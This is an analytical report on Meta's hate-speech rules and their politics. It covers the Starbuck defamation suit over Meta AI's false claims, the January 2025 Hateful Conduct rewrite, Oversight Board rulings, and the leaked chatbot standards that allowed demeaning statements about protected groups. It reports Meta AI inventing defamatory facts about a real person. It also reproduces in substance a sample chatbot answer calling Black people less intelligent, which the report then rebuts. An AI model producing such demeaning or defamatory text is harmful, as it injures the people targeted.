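Robby Starbuck, an American activist against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta for defamation in Delaware in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot, Meta AI, had falsely claimed that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He had complained to Meta in August 2024, but according to his lawsuit the chatbot kept making false statements about him. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, publicly apologised.

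The parties settled in August 2025 without disclosing any payment. Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on reducing factual errors and "ideological and political bias" in its AI. No court ruled on whether Meta was liable. Neither side appears to have published what he recommended or what Meta changed as a result. In October 2025, Starbuck filed a similar lawsuit against Google.

The settlement went well beyond the defamation claim. Defamation law protects people's reputations whatever their politics, and a socialist whom Meta AI falsely accused of rioting could have sued on the same basis. One man's case also cannot establish that a model treats conservatives worse, because models invent damaging facts about people of all political views. Showing bias would require asking the same questions about comparable activists on the left and comparing the error rates. The settlement may have made Meta more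 attentive to conservative complaints, but it did not add political views to any list of protected characteristics.

### Should a hate rule cover political views?

The best argument for adding political views is their similarity to religion. If a developer protects people for their religious beliefs, which they can in principle abandon, it cannot exclude politics merely because people choose it. Many people inherit their politics from their parents, build friendships around it and would suffer socially if they changed sides. A developer could also extend the distinction it already makes between a religion and its followers, so that users could attack conservatism or socialism as harshly as they liked but not conservatives or socialists as people.

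Partisan hostility also appears to affect how people treat each other. In an experiment published in 2015, the political scientists Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked Americans to choose between two school pupils for a scholarship. Roughly four in five Democrats and Republicans chose the pupil who shared their party, often even when the other had better grades. Party had a larger effect than race. The experiment measured discrimination but not how much insulting text contributes to it.

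Governments have also imprisoned and killed huge numbers of people for their politics. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, for example, the army and its allies killed at least several hundred thousand supposed communists. The drafters of the 1948 Genocide Convention considered including political groups but left them out, partly because of Soviet opposition. A developer that copies traditional lists of protected groups may therefore repeat an omission based more on diplomacy than on who needed protection.

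The main objection is that politics consists largely of attacking opponents. Voters criticise a party's programme and also its supporters, whom they often call selfish, ignorant or cruel. A developer can usually separate a religious doctrine from its believers, but separating a political view from its supporters is much harder, because supporting a policy is an act that affects other people. "Anyone who votes to close this hospital is heartless" insults a group defined by its political views, but it is also an ordinary campaign statement. A hate rule that banned such statements would make a model almost useless for satire or polemic.

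Some political views are also hostile to people the rule already protects. If political opinion were on the list, "racists are contemptible" would be an insult based on a protected characteristic. The developer would then need a limit like the one in *Grainger*, which denied protection to the English nationalist in *Thomas*. A tribunal hears evidence about one person's belief and publishes its reasons, whereas a company would have to write a general rule about which political movements deserve respect, probably during an election. Each excluded movement would have grounds to call it biased. Excluding only support for violence, as Northern Ireland does, would be easier to apply but would leave non-violent racists protected.

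A rule against hatred based on political views would also protect a governing party's supporters, and the party may use it to suppress criticism. A minister could describe mockery of the government's voters as hatred and press a developer to block it. Religious majorities can apply similar pressure, but a ruling party also controls procurement and regulation.

These objections are strong against a rule that covers every insult, but much weaker against one that covers only dehumanisation and calls for persecution. Little is lost if a model refuses to explain why Republicans should be put in camps. OpenAI already prohibits using its models for persecution, and its sample refusal about Christians covers internment based on "religion, race, or identity", a phrase that may or may not include politics. Naming political affiliation in the rule on dehumanisation and persecution would make clear that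 it is covered, without changing how models treat ordinary political abuse.

The case for adding political affiliation to a discrimination rule is even stronger, because a landlord can hold any opinion of Republicans and still rent to them. The District of Columbia has enforced such a rule for decades, with an exception that lets political organisations prefer people who share their views. A developer that copied this rule would stop landlords from using its model to screen tenants by party, even where the law allows it. A campaign could still use the model to recruit its own supporters.

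## Meta's January 2025 rewrite of its hateful-conduct rules

Meta's Hateful Conduct policy governs what people post on its platforms. Meta has separate internal standards for AI model output. On 7 January 2025 the company rewrote the policy, previously called Hate Speech. The rewrite kept all ten protected characteristics but deleted or narrowed many of the bans attached to them, so some groups still on the list lost protection.

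### The list and the two tiers

Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, as it read in late November 2026, forbids direct attacks on people because of their race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity or serious disease. Political views are not on the list. The policy protects age only in combination with a listed trait, so it covers elderly women but not pensioners in general. It gives occupation "some protections" on the same condition. Meta may also treat a word as a proxy for a listed trait where local usage supports it. OpenAI's definition of hate has no such rule.

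Facebook first sorted attacks by severity in August 2018, using three tiers, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression think tank, but the policy now has two. Tier 1 covers comparisons to animals, germs or savages, claims that a group are terrorists or sexual predators, hopes that they will die or fall ill, and slurs. It also covers stereotypes with a violent history, such as Holocaust denial or references to Dalits as menial labourers. Tier 2 covers insults about character, intelligence or hygiene, calls for exclusion or segregation, and some swearing.

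Meta bans both Tier 1 and Tier 2 attacks, but immigration status counts as a ground only in Tier 1. A post that compares Muslims to pigs breaks Tier 1 and one that calls them stupid breaks Tier 2, but a post that calls refugees stupid breaks neither. A post arguing that Islam is false is usually allowed, because the policy protects people "rather than concepts or institutions". Meta makes an exception when an attack on a belief is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination.

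### What Meta changed on 7 January

The change log marks Meta's deletions and additions. The table shows the main ones.

| Subject | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Mental illness and abnormality | Tier 2 ban, for every listed trait | Permission when based on gender or sexual orientation |
| Comparisons to objects | Tier 1 ban, with examples: women as property, Black people as farm equipment, transgender people as "it" | Ban only on the farm-equipment comparison, now as a harmful stereotype |
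| Filth, faeces and disease | Tier 1 ban on comparisons | No Tier 1 ban; Tier 2 ban on allegations of dirtiness |
| Denying that a group exists | Tier 1 ban | No ban |
| Allegations of crime | Tier 1 ban, including theft | Tier 1 ban for violent and sexual crime; Tier 2 ban for "basic criminality" |
| Exclusion from jobs | Tier 2 ban | Same ban, with exceptions for military, police and teaching jobs |
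| Exclusion from spaces | Tier 2 ban, with an exception for health and support groups | Same ban, with wider exceptions for toilets, sports and some schools |
| Contempt | Tier 2 ban on phrases such as "I hate" and on declaring oneself racist | Tier 2 ban only on claims that a group causes sickness |
| Superiority | Tier 2 ban on calling one group better than another | Tier 2 ban only on unsupported comparisons of inherent intelligence |

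The first change most clearly gives some listed traits less protection than others. A user may now call gay people mentally ill, but may not say this of Catholics or Black people. Meta cites "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" and the casual use of words like "weird" as its reasons. The exception refers to gender generally, so a user may also call women crazy.

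Meta deleted its bans on calling women property and transgender people "it" without writing an explicit permission in their place. But the remaining definition of dehumanising speech covers only comparisons to animals, pathogens and other "sub-human life forms", not to household objects. A moderator who wanted to remove "women are property" would have to treat it as an insult, perhaps an allegation of worthlessness.

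Meta added both exceptions and a general explanation to its rules on exclusion. Users may argue for keeping women out of combat roles, for instance, or for keeping gay people out of teaching if the argument rests on religious belief. Meta explains that people sometimes "call for exclusion or use insulting language" when they discuss transgender rights, immigration or homosexuality, and that the policy allows for this. It is unclear how much the policy allows, since Tier 2 still forbids slogans such as "No X allowed!". Meta previously made a much smaller allowance, for break-ups and support groups, and required users to make their intent clear. The new allowance has no such requirement.

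Meta also deleted a sentence explaining that it banned hate speech because such speech intimidates and excludes people and can sometimes encourage offline violence. The deletion changed no specific ban, but people often consider a rule's purpose when interpreting it. The policy still describes harmful stereotypes as "often linked with offline violence", although *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025), an analysis for the terms-tracking project Open Terms Archive, says the rewrite removed every mention of offline violence. Meta also still bans some content that Schneider lists as newly permitted, such as calls to expel a listed group, which Tier 2 now covers as "general exclusion".

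A few edits made the rules stricter or at least more explicit. Tier 2 now bans arguing for a group's incarceration, so a post demanding camps for Christians clearly breaks it. Tier 1 now names paedophiles alongside sexual predators. People often accuse gay and transgender people of paedophilia.

Meta also removed a sentence from the old policy that mentioned extra restrictions on paid content. In 2024, Meta's *Inflammatory content* rules for advertisers banned Tier 2 attacks based on legal immigration status, so an advertiser could not call refugees stupid, although an ordinary user could. Deleting the sentence does not show that Meta dropped the advertising rule.

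### The examples Meta gave its moderators

Two days after the announcement, The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) published training material in which Meta marked hypothetical posts "Allow" or "Remove". Meta's spokesman Andy Stone then said the company had wrongly marked one post, a slur beneath a photo of a 17-year-old transgender girl, as acceptable. His correction in effect confirmed that the document was genuine. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* gave further examples from Meta's unpublished guidelines.

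The table compares some of these examples with the published policy. The one about "it" comes from Platformer and the others from The Intercept.

| Hypothetical post | Instruction | Does the published policy support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants are filth (paraphrased) | Allow | Yes, because Tier 2 does not cover immigration status |
| "Mexican immigrants are trash!" | Allow | Doubtful, because Tier 2 protects national origin |
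| "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" | Remove | Yes, as an allegation of dirtiness |
| "Trans people are mentally ill" | Allow | Yes, under the new exception |
| "Lesbians are so stupid" | Remove | Yes, because the exception does not cover stupidity |
| A trans person is an "it" (paraphrased) | Allow | Yes, because Meta deleted the ban |
| "Japanese are all Yakuza" | Allow | Doubtful, because Tier 2 bans allegations of basic criminality |
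| "I'm a proud racist" | Allow | Only partly, because the policy's summary still bans contempt |

Most of the instructions follow from the public text, but the example about Mexican immigrants is harder to justify. Although Meta bans calling Mexicans worthless, adding the word "immigrants" seems to have moved the insult into the category with weaker protection.

The Yakuza example conflicts with the public text more directly. The training material says "ALL behavioral statements" are now acceptable, including generalisations about crime, yet the published Tier 2 bans allegations of "basic criminality". Under the same training material, moderators must remove a post calling all Black people drug dealers. No published rule explains the difference, though Meta may consider the stereotype about Black people more harmful.

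The public policy's opening summary also conflicts with its detailed list. The summary says Meta will remove "expressions of contempt or disgust" aimed at protected groups, but the list now covers only claims that a group causes sickness, such as "make me vomit". The training material for moderators takes the more permissive reading, under which "I hate" and "I don't like" no longer break the rules. Someone who read only the summary would expect Meta to remove "I hate Muslims", but a moderator following the training material would probably leave it up.

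Meta can change the effect of its rule on slurs without editing the rule. Its published definition of a slur stayed essentially the same, but according to the leaked document, the company removed a common slur for transgender people from its list of designated slurs, which users cannot read.

### Meta's reasons

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the changes in a video that Hendrix (2025) reproduces in full in *Transcript*. He said that Meta's restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse" and that people had used them to shut out those with different ideas. He also said that Meta's moderation systems made too many mistakes, and that wrongly removing just 1 per cent of posts would affect millions of people.

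To reduce mistakes, Meta limited its automatic filters to illegal content and severe violations. For milder violations, it would wait for someone to report a post before acting. It also raised the level of confidence its systems needed to remove content, and began using large language models to recheck some posts before it took action. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

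Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended the new rules by arguing that people should be able to say on Facebook what they can say on television or in Congress. Meta applied the rules worldwide at once, though his comparison was with American institutions. It ended its fact-checking programme only in the United States at first.

The argument about mistakes supports the enforcement changes better than the new rules. A company can require more confidence before removing a post without changing what it forbids. Simpler rules can also reduce errors, but an exception for mental illness that applies to only two of ten traits makes the rule more complicated.

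Kaplan's argument does address the rules themselves, and it has some merit. Whether transgender women should compete in women's sports is a contested political question, and banning one answer would have prevented users from debating it. But his test would justify loosening the rules far more than Meta did. A member of Congress can call lesbians stupid in a speech without legal penalty, yet Meta still removes the same insult, so the company has made its own choice about which insults belong in political debate.

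Supporters of looser moderation praised the announcement. FIRE, an American free-speech group, said it closely matched recommendations the group had made in 2024. In the commentary *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, Inserra (2025), a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, approved of loosening rules that restricted "important social speech" and of the effort to reduce mistakes.

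Politics clearly affected the timing. Kaplan told Fox News that Donald Trump's return to office had given Meta "a real opportunity" after years of pressure to remove more content. When a presenter asked whether the changes would outlast Trump's term, Kaplan answered that free expression "runs deep" for Zuckerberg.

### The objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had criticised Meta for years for removing too much content. In its first response, EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation makes mistakes, and hoped Meta would loosen its rules uniformly, not just on "hot-button U.S. political topics".

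EFF reversed its position within days, after reading the new policy. It objected that Meta had been selective about which speech to free. EFF had long asked Meta to stop removing posts about abortion and posts by LGBTQ people, sex workers and political dissidents. The new hate rules did nothing about those removals and mostly made it easier to attack LGBTQ people. The objection is hard to answer because EFF accepts Meta's goal of freeing speech and criticizes how unevenly the company pursued it.

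Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, told The Intercept that moderation had always involved political choices, so Meta could not claim that the new rules were more neutral than the old ones. She gave the freedom to attack groups that conservatives dislike as an example of political favouritism. She also defended the old rules, saying that hate speech often leads to real-world conduct.

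LGBTQ organisations objected to the policy's vocabulary as well as its permissions. The word "transgenderism" suggests that being transgender is an ideology. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, argues that this framing "reduces a core identity to an opinion that can be debated", according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*. Meta lets users attack ideas much more freely than people, so if being transgender is treated as an idea, more hostility towards transgender people looks like criticism of a concept.

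Platformer reported that Alex Schultz, Meta's chief marketing officer and most senior gay executive, suggested internally that seeing friends and relatives abused online might increase public support for LGBTQ rights. Even if he was right, the abuse would harm the people it targeted.

Some lawyers in Britain have argued that the new rules breach the Online Safety Act 2023. The act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including content that amounts to an offence of stirring up hatred. Most of the newly permitted insults are lawful in Britain, so allowing them does not by itself break that duty.

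The argument is stronger for children. Section 62 of the act classes content as harmful to children if it is abusive and targets race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment. Platforms that children are likely to use must take proportionate steps to protect them from it. A post calling transgender people freaks, which Meta's guidance allows, could well qualify. Meta might then have to keep the post out of children's feeds, though it would not have to ban it for adults. No British court appears to have ruled on the point.

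### The Oversight Board's decisions

Meta funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions but operates independently. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not. On 23 April 2025, the Board published 11 decisions, its first to consider the new rules. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says Meta announced the changes "hastily", outside its regular procedure, and shared no information about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The changes did not alter the outcome of any of the cases.

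#### Transgender people

The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) concerned two posts from the United States. One video shows a woman confronting a transgender woman in a university toilet. The other shows a transgender girl winning a race, with a caption that names her and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". A majority of the Board upheld Meta's decision to leave both posts up, reasoning that they addressed matters of public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence or discrimination.

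Every member agreed that the posts complied with the new Hateful Conduct policy, but they disagreed about the old one, which included a ban on denying that a group exists. Meta deleted that ban in January. A minority thought both posts had broken it because the captions treated transgender identity as a delusion. Meta and the majority interpreted the ban more narrowly. In their view, saying that one person is not a girl does not deny that transgender people exist.

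The decision also revealed that two of the exceptions were already in Meta's unpublished guidance before the rewrite. One let users call for excluding people from sports by gender. The other let them call for the same exclusion from toilets, but only when a specialist team reviewed the post. Transgender users therefore had less protection than the published policy led them to expect. In January Meta published both exceptions and told all moderators to apply the one on toilets. The majority welcomed the added transparency.

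Tech Policy Press' *Meta's Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* criticised the majority for ignoring research about Libs of TikTok, the account behind the posts. The Board's minority had cited evidence linking the account to harassment and threats. The majority knew the account spread harsh anti-transgender material but did not think this made the two posts incitement.

#### Migrants

In October 2024, the Oversight Board said it would examine whether protecting migrants only from the most severe attacks was adequate, according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (2024). The Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) explained how the January rewrite had reduced migrants' protection but did not recommend extending full protection to them.

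Meta treats immigration status as a "quasi-protected characteristic", so only Tier 1 applies to migrants. When Meta moved allegations of lesser crimes to Tier 2, migrants lost protection from them without any edit to the clause about migrants, while groups on the main list kept it. A user may now write that most migrants are thieves, though the published policy still forbids calling Muslims thieves.

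An unpublished rule weakens Tier 1 further. Under the public policy, Tier 1 does not cover attacks on less than half of a group. Under Meta's internal guidance, moderators should also leave a post up if it is unclear whether it means more than half. "Immigrants are rapists" may therefore be allowed, although "most immigrants are rapists" is a violation.

One of the two cases depended on this presumption. A German page posted an apparently AI-generated image of a blonde woman making a stop gesture, with text saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta left it up because it was unclear whether the text meant all, most or some migrants. A majority of the Board ordered Meta to remove it, finding that an unqualified statement conveys an attack on the whole group. The majority also ordered Meta to remove a Polish party's meme that used "murzyn", a word for Black people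 that most members considered a slur. A minority would have left both posts up.

The majority asked Meta to reverse the presumption, so that a user who meant only some migrants would have to write "some". This seems to fit ordinary language better, because someone who says "wasps sting" does not usually mean a minority of wasps. The dissenting members replied that users should not have to explain themselves so carefully in a political argument, particularly about crime and immigration before an election.

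### Meta's answers

In June 2025 Meta refused to reverse the presumption. Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), a page the company updated with its responses, says a reversal would probably restrict legitimate speech. Meta defended its approach by citing posts about "some" or "lots of" a group. But the Board's proposal would have allowed posts about "some" migrants anyway, and Meta said less about posts with no qualifier. It agreed to consult affected groups when it audits its lists of slurs, and began considering whether to add "murzyn".

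Meta's answers on transgender people were mostly non-committal. The Board had asked Meta to study how the new rules might harm LGBTQ people, reduce those harms and report every six months. It had also asked Meta to remove "transgenderism" and improve how people report bullying. Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), as updated in June 2025, lists all four recommendations as "assessing feasibility" and says that clarity "may sometimes require including language considered offensive to some". The Board's suggested replacement, "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation", would have been just as clear.

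Meta also said it had assessed the risks before January and taken other safeguards into account, such as user reports. It does not appear to have published that assessment. Meta's (2025) human rights report, published that December, covers 2024 and expressly excludes the January changes.

Helle Thorning-Schmidt, the Board's co-chair and a former Danish prime minister, had said that she and others were "very concerned" about the effect on transgender people, according to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025). In late November 2026, nineteen months after the Board's decisions, the policy still contained the word "transgenderism", and the latest revision in its change log was apparently the January 2025 rewrite.

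### Evidence on the effects

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes several measures for hateful conduct, including prevalence (roughly, how much of what people view breaks the rules), the amount of content Meta acts on, and the share it finds before anyone reports it. Each one measures violations of the rules in force at the time, so comparing the figures from before and after January 2025 gives little information about how much hostility users saw.

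Suppose users posted a thousand claims that migrants are thieves in December 2024 and another thousand in February 2025. Only the first thousand violated the policy, so measured prevalence would fall even though readers saw the same content. Removals for hateful conduct did fall in early 2025, but narrower rules and less active filters would both reduce removals even if the amount of abuse did not fall.

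Bullying and harassment is a better comparison, because Meta did not revise that policy in January. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views in the last quarter of 2024 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed this to a rise in such posts in March. It also reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. If both figures are right, the early result was the trade-off Zuckerberg had described, with far fewer mistakes and slightly more abuse. One quarter of data is too little to be confident in that result, and outsiders cannot check Meta's count of its mistakes.

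The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, predicted a far larger effect. It estimated that the changes could affect 97 per cent of Meta's enforcement in areas such as hate speech and bullying, and let through nearly 277 million more harmful posts a year. This is better read as an upper limit than a forecast, because the Center in effect assumed that Meta would stop acting on everything it used to find by itself. But Meta kept its filters for severe violations, and users can still report the rest.

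Campaigners against the rewrite also surveyed about 7,000 users in 2025, and most respondents said they felt less safe expressing themselves on Meta's platforms. The respondents were not a random sample. People who answer a campaign's survey are more likely to have suffered abuse or to dislike the new rules already, so the percentages cannot be applied to Meta's users as a whole. The survey also had no comparable results from before January 2025. It is still useful evidence that some people in the affected groups reported harm that Meta's own statistics would miss if the posts responsible no longer broke any rule.

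## Meta's internal standards for what its chatbots may say

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to demean people because of a protected characteristic, but not to dehumanise them. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", covered Meta AI and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

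The standards are more than 200 pages long and define which outputs staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the models, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved them.

The standards set a minimum, since acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". A contractor was not supposed to mark an acceptable answer as a violation, but could presumably still prefer a better one. The effect of such a minimum on a model depends on what else raters reward. If they also score answers for helpfulness, a hostile paragraph that does what the user asked may score higher than a polite refusal. Meta has not explained how it combined the standards with ratings for helpfulness.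 The Reuters report describes the document but gives no figures on how often Meta AI wrote such answers, so it is evidence of what Meta permitted, not of what users usually saw.

### How the standards sort answers

The standards pair sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable answers, with notes explaining the difference. If a user asked for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift topless with her hands over her breasts, for instance, the model could acceptably respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. For the prompt "man disemboweling a woman", the model could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw but not attacking her with it.

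Contractors can apply pairs like these more easily than an abstract rule because each pair gives a concrete case on either side of the limit. The pairs help less with answers that fall between those cases.

The standards' general rules barred Meta AI from encouraging users to break the law and from giving definitive legal, medical or financial advice in phrases such as "I recommend". They allowed it to write false content if it explicitly acknowledged that the content was untrue. In Meta's example, it could write an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia, as long as it added a disclaimer that this was false.

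### Demeaning and dehumanising statements

Meta banned its chatbots from using hate speech but made an exception that removed much of the ban's effect. The exception, quoted in Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* (2025), allowed chatbots to "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics". They still could not dehumanise people on that basis.

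A demeaning statement presents a group as inferior, for example as less intelligent or honest, while a dehumanising one denies that its members are fully human, usually by comparing them to animals. A user who asked Meta AI for an essay expressing contempt for Muslims could therefore have received one that called them stupid, but not one that called them vermin.

Other developers forbid both kinds of statement. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits demeaning as well as dehumanising language, and Google's guidelines for the Gemini app rule out suggestions that a protected group is inferior. Meta's exception is closer to its own platform rules on migrants, which protect them only from the most severe attacks. The chatbot standards gave every protected group roughly that level of protection.

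The exception also made the list of protected characteristics less important. Most hate rules let a model insult chess players but not Muslims, so it matters which traits the developer lists. If a model may demean both groups, the list matters only for dehumanising statements. Adding caste or immigration status to the list would not have stopped the chatbot from calling Dalits or refugees stupid.

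Raters also have to judge for themselves much of what "demean" and "dehumanise" cover. Calling a group parasites is probably dehumanising, but calling its members filth, property or "it" is harder to classify. Meta dropped most comparisons to objects from its platform ban on dehumanising speech in January 2025, but it is unclear from the published extracts of the chatbot standards whether raters should have applied the same change.

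### The example about race and intelligence

Meta illustrated the rule with a user who asks for a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Mediaite's *Meta Updates AI After Bombshell Report Reveals ‘Sensual’ Chats with Kids* reproduces both sample answers. The one Meta labeled acceptable opens with the claim in crude terms. It then states that intelligence in the United States is measured mainly by IQ tests and that white people score higher on them on average, which it calls a fact.

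The unacceptable answer is identical to the acceptable one, including the opening insult, except for an added sentence that compares Black people to monkeys. A contractor comparing the two would learn that the insult was acceptable and the animal comparison was not.

The test scores do not support the insult, because a group's average is a poor guide to any one member's score. Suppose the pupils at two schools average 100 and 95 on a test, and scores at both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. About 37 per cent of pupils at the lower-scoring school would score above the other school's average. If one pupil were picked at random from each school, the pupil from the lower-scoring school would do better about 41 per cent of the time. These results would not justify saying that the pupils of one school "are dumber" than those of the other.

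A gap in average scores also does not show what caused it. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin gave the example of a farmer who sows handfuls of seed from the same mixed bag in rich soil and in poor soil. Genes may explain much of the variation in height within each plot, but the soil explains the average difference between the plots. Black and white Americans have on average had very different schooling, wealth, health care and exposure to discrimination, so a gap in scores cannot by itself show a difference in inherent ability.

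Average IQ scores also change too quickly for genes to explain. In many countries they rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century. William Dickens and James Flynn estimated in 2006 that Black Americans had narrowed the gap with white Americans by four to seven points between 1972 and 2002, though other researchers disputed the size of the change. IQ tests also measure only some mental skills, and the people who take them differ in how much they have practiced similar tasks.

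The accepted answer moves from a claim about averages to a claim about people and presents both as fact. A model asked about the scores could avoid this by reporting the gap, explaining what is known about the causes, and leaving out the insult.

The example also seems inconsistent with Meta's rule on false content. The rule required a disclaimer on a made-up story about one member of the royal family, yet the chatbot could make an unsupported claim about tens of millions of Black Americans and end with an assurance that it was true. Whoever wrote the example may have thought the sentence about average scores made the paragraph accurate enough to need no disclaimer.

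### One paragraph under three sets of rules

Meta had at least three sets of rules that might be relevant to the accepted answer, each written for different people. The table applies them to that answer and to the version with the animal comparison.

| Rules | Whom they address | Accepted answer | Version with the animal comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI: Content Risk Standards, as reported in August 2025 | Staff and contractors who build and train Meta's chatbots | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
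| Hateful Conduct policy, since January 2025 | People who post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads | Probably a breach of Tier 2 | Breach of Tier 1 |
| Llama 4 acceptable use policy, April 2025 | People and companies that use the Llama 4 models | No clear breach, unless the user harasses or deceives someone with it | The same, though easier to call abuse |

#### The platform rules

Meta's Hateful Conduct policy bans "allegations of stupidity" against a protected group, and the accepted answer opens with such an allegation. The policy also bans "unsupported comparisons" of groups' inherent intellectual capacity, but a user who posted the answer could cite the test scores to argue that the comparison was supported.

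That argument might have worked with some moderators. In training material that The Intercept published in January 2025, Meta told moderators to remove a bare statement that white people are more intelligent than Black people, but to allow a post whose author claimed to have read a statistical study showing that Jewish people are smarter than Christians. The material did not make clear whether the author had to link to the study or could just mention it.

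The accepted answer is still worse for the user than the post about a study, because it contains an insult, while the post makes a favourable comparison. Moderators also had to remove a post that called lesbians stupid and included no statistics. Removal is therefore more likely, but not certain.

The difference between what Meta's chatbot could write and what a user could post is clearer when the text offers no evidence. The note on demeaning statements, as quoted, does not require any, so a one-line claim that white people are more intelligent than Black people would have been acceptable from the chatbot. The moderation material gives almost exactly that line as an example of content to remove.

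The difference would have been greater under the platform rules in force before January 2025. Those rules listed "dumb" and "stupid" among the banned insults and banned calling one protected group better or worse than another, with no exception for claims that cite evidence. It is not publicly known when Meta wrote the chatbot example, so it is unclear whether those rules and the example were ever in force at the same time.

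The platform rules apply only once a user copies Meta AI's paragraph into a post, and the user, not Meta, then faces the penalty. A user can post the paragraph to condemn it without penalty, because the policy allows people to share hateful material for that purpose if their intention is clear.

#### The Llama policy

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) has no hate rule, and its discrimination clause does not cover a racist paragraph, because the paragraph does not deny anyone a job, a loan or a home. Its harassment ban could apply to someone who sent the paragraph to Black colleagues, but does not clearly apply to someone who only requested it privately. The policy also bans intentionally deceiving others with disinformation, which could cover someone who knew the paragraph's argument was false and spread it as science. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same clauses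 on harassment, discrimination and disinformation.

These terms bind anyone who accepts Meta's licence, but Meta does not need a licence to use its own model, so the internal standards did not contradict the Llama policy. Meta had no published rule in any of these documents that clearly stopped its models from producing the paragraph.

### What Meta conceded

After Reuters asked questions, Meta removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic role play with minors. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the examples and notes "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that Meta had enforced its rules on such conversations inconsistently.

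Meta made no such concession about race. It had no comment on the examples about Black people's intelligence or the British royal. Stone told Reuters that the company had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, and Meta declined to provide the updated document. The news site Common Dreams noted that Stone had not said Meta had revised the standards to disallow racist content.

When Meta said it had removed erroneous examples, it was much more likely referring only to those about sexual content involving minors than to all of the document's hypotheticals. Engadget's summary could suggest the broader reading, because it gives Meta's position as being that the hypotheticals were mistaken annotations, separate from the policy itself, and had been removed. But in the statement Engadget quotes, Meta calls only "the examples and notes in question" erroneous, and the only prohibited content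 it mentions is sexual content involving minors. Stone also told Reuters that other passages had not been revised.

Meta's distinction between a policy and its annotations also matters little to the contractors who rate answers. A contractor rating an answer about race will look for the most similar example and follow its label. If that example contradicts the policy, it probably influences the ratings, and through them the model, more than the policy does. Still, Meta's lawyers and ethicist may have scrutinized some annotations less than the general rules when they approved a 200-page document.

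### Inquiries and court filings since August 2025

Most of the official response concerned children. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, announced an investigation the day after the Reuters report. He would examine whether Meta's AI products "enable exploitation, deception" and other harms, according to News Sniffer's *Meta faces backlash over AI policy that lets bots have ‘sensual’ conversations*. The technology site Wccftech reported that he also told Meta to preserve its records. Senator Edward Markey cited the standards in a letter of 8 September 2025, published by his office, and urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. That month the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

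Ten Republican and Democratic senators, including Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 19 August 2025 (Senator Schatz's office, 2025). They addressed protected groups more directly than other senators did, objecting that the standards let chatbots demean people based on sex, disability and religion. They asked what Meta had changed in 2025, who had to approve the original rules, and how the company would stop its chatbots from producing discriminatory content for children, and they requested the updated policies by 1 September. But their question about discriminatory content covered only young users, so Meta could have answered it fully without explaining what an adult may ask for.

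New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms. A filing in the case, made public in January 2026, summarizes a meeting on 20 February 2024 about chatbot companions. According to Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026), Zuckerberg wanted to present the company's approach as one of "choice and non-censorship" and to be less restrictive than staff had proposed. Stone said the state had cherry-picked the documents, which include no messages written by Zuckerberg.

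That meeting was about sexual conversation, particularly what adults could discuss with a chatbot. It is not evidence that Zuckerberg knew of or approved the rule on demeaning statements about protected groups. A general preference for fewer restrictions might have influenced both the meeting and the rule, but nobody has published a record of why Meta adopted the rule.

No revised version of that rule appeared to be public in early December 2026. Meta was already revising the document in August 2025, so it may have changed the rule without announcing it. Meta has also released a newer family of models, Muse, and outsiders do not know which standards the company's raters use for them.

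In a blog post titled *15th August 2025*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the leaked document grim but regretted that such documents stay secret, because he considers them among the best descriptions of how a chatbot should behave. His point applies to the rule on demeaning statements, which a user could not have discovered by reading all of Meta's public policies.

### Hosting speech and producing it

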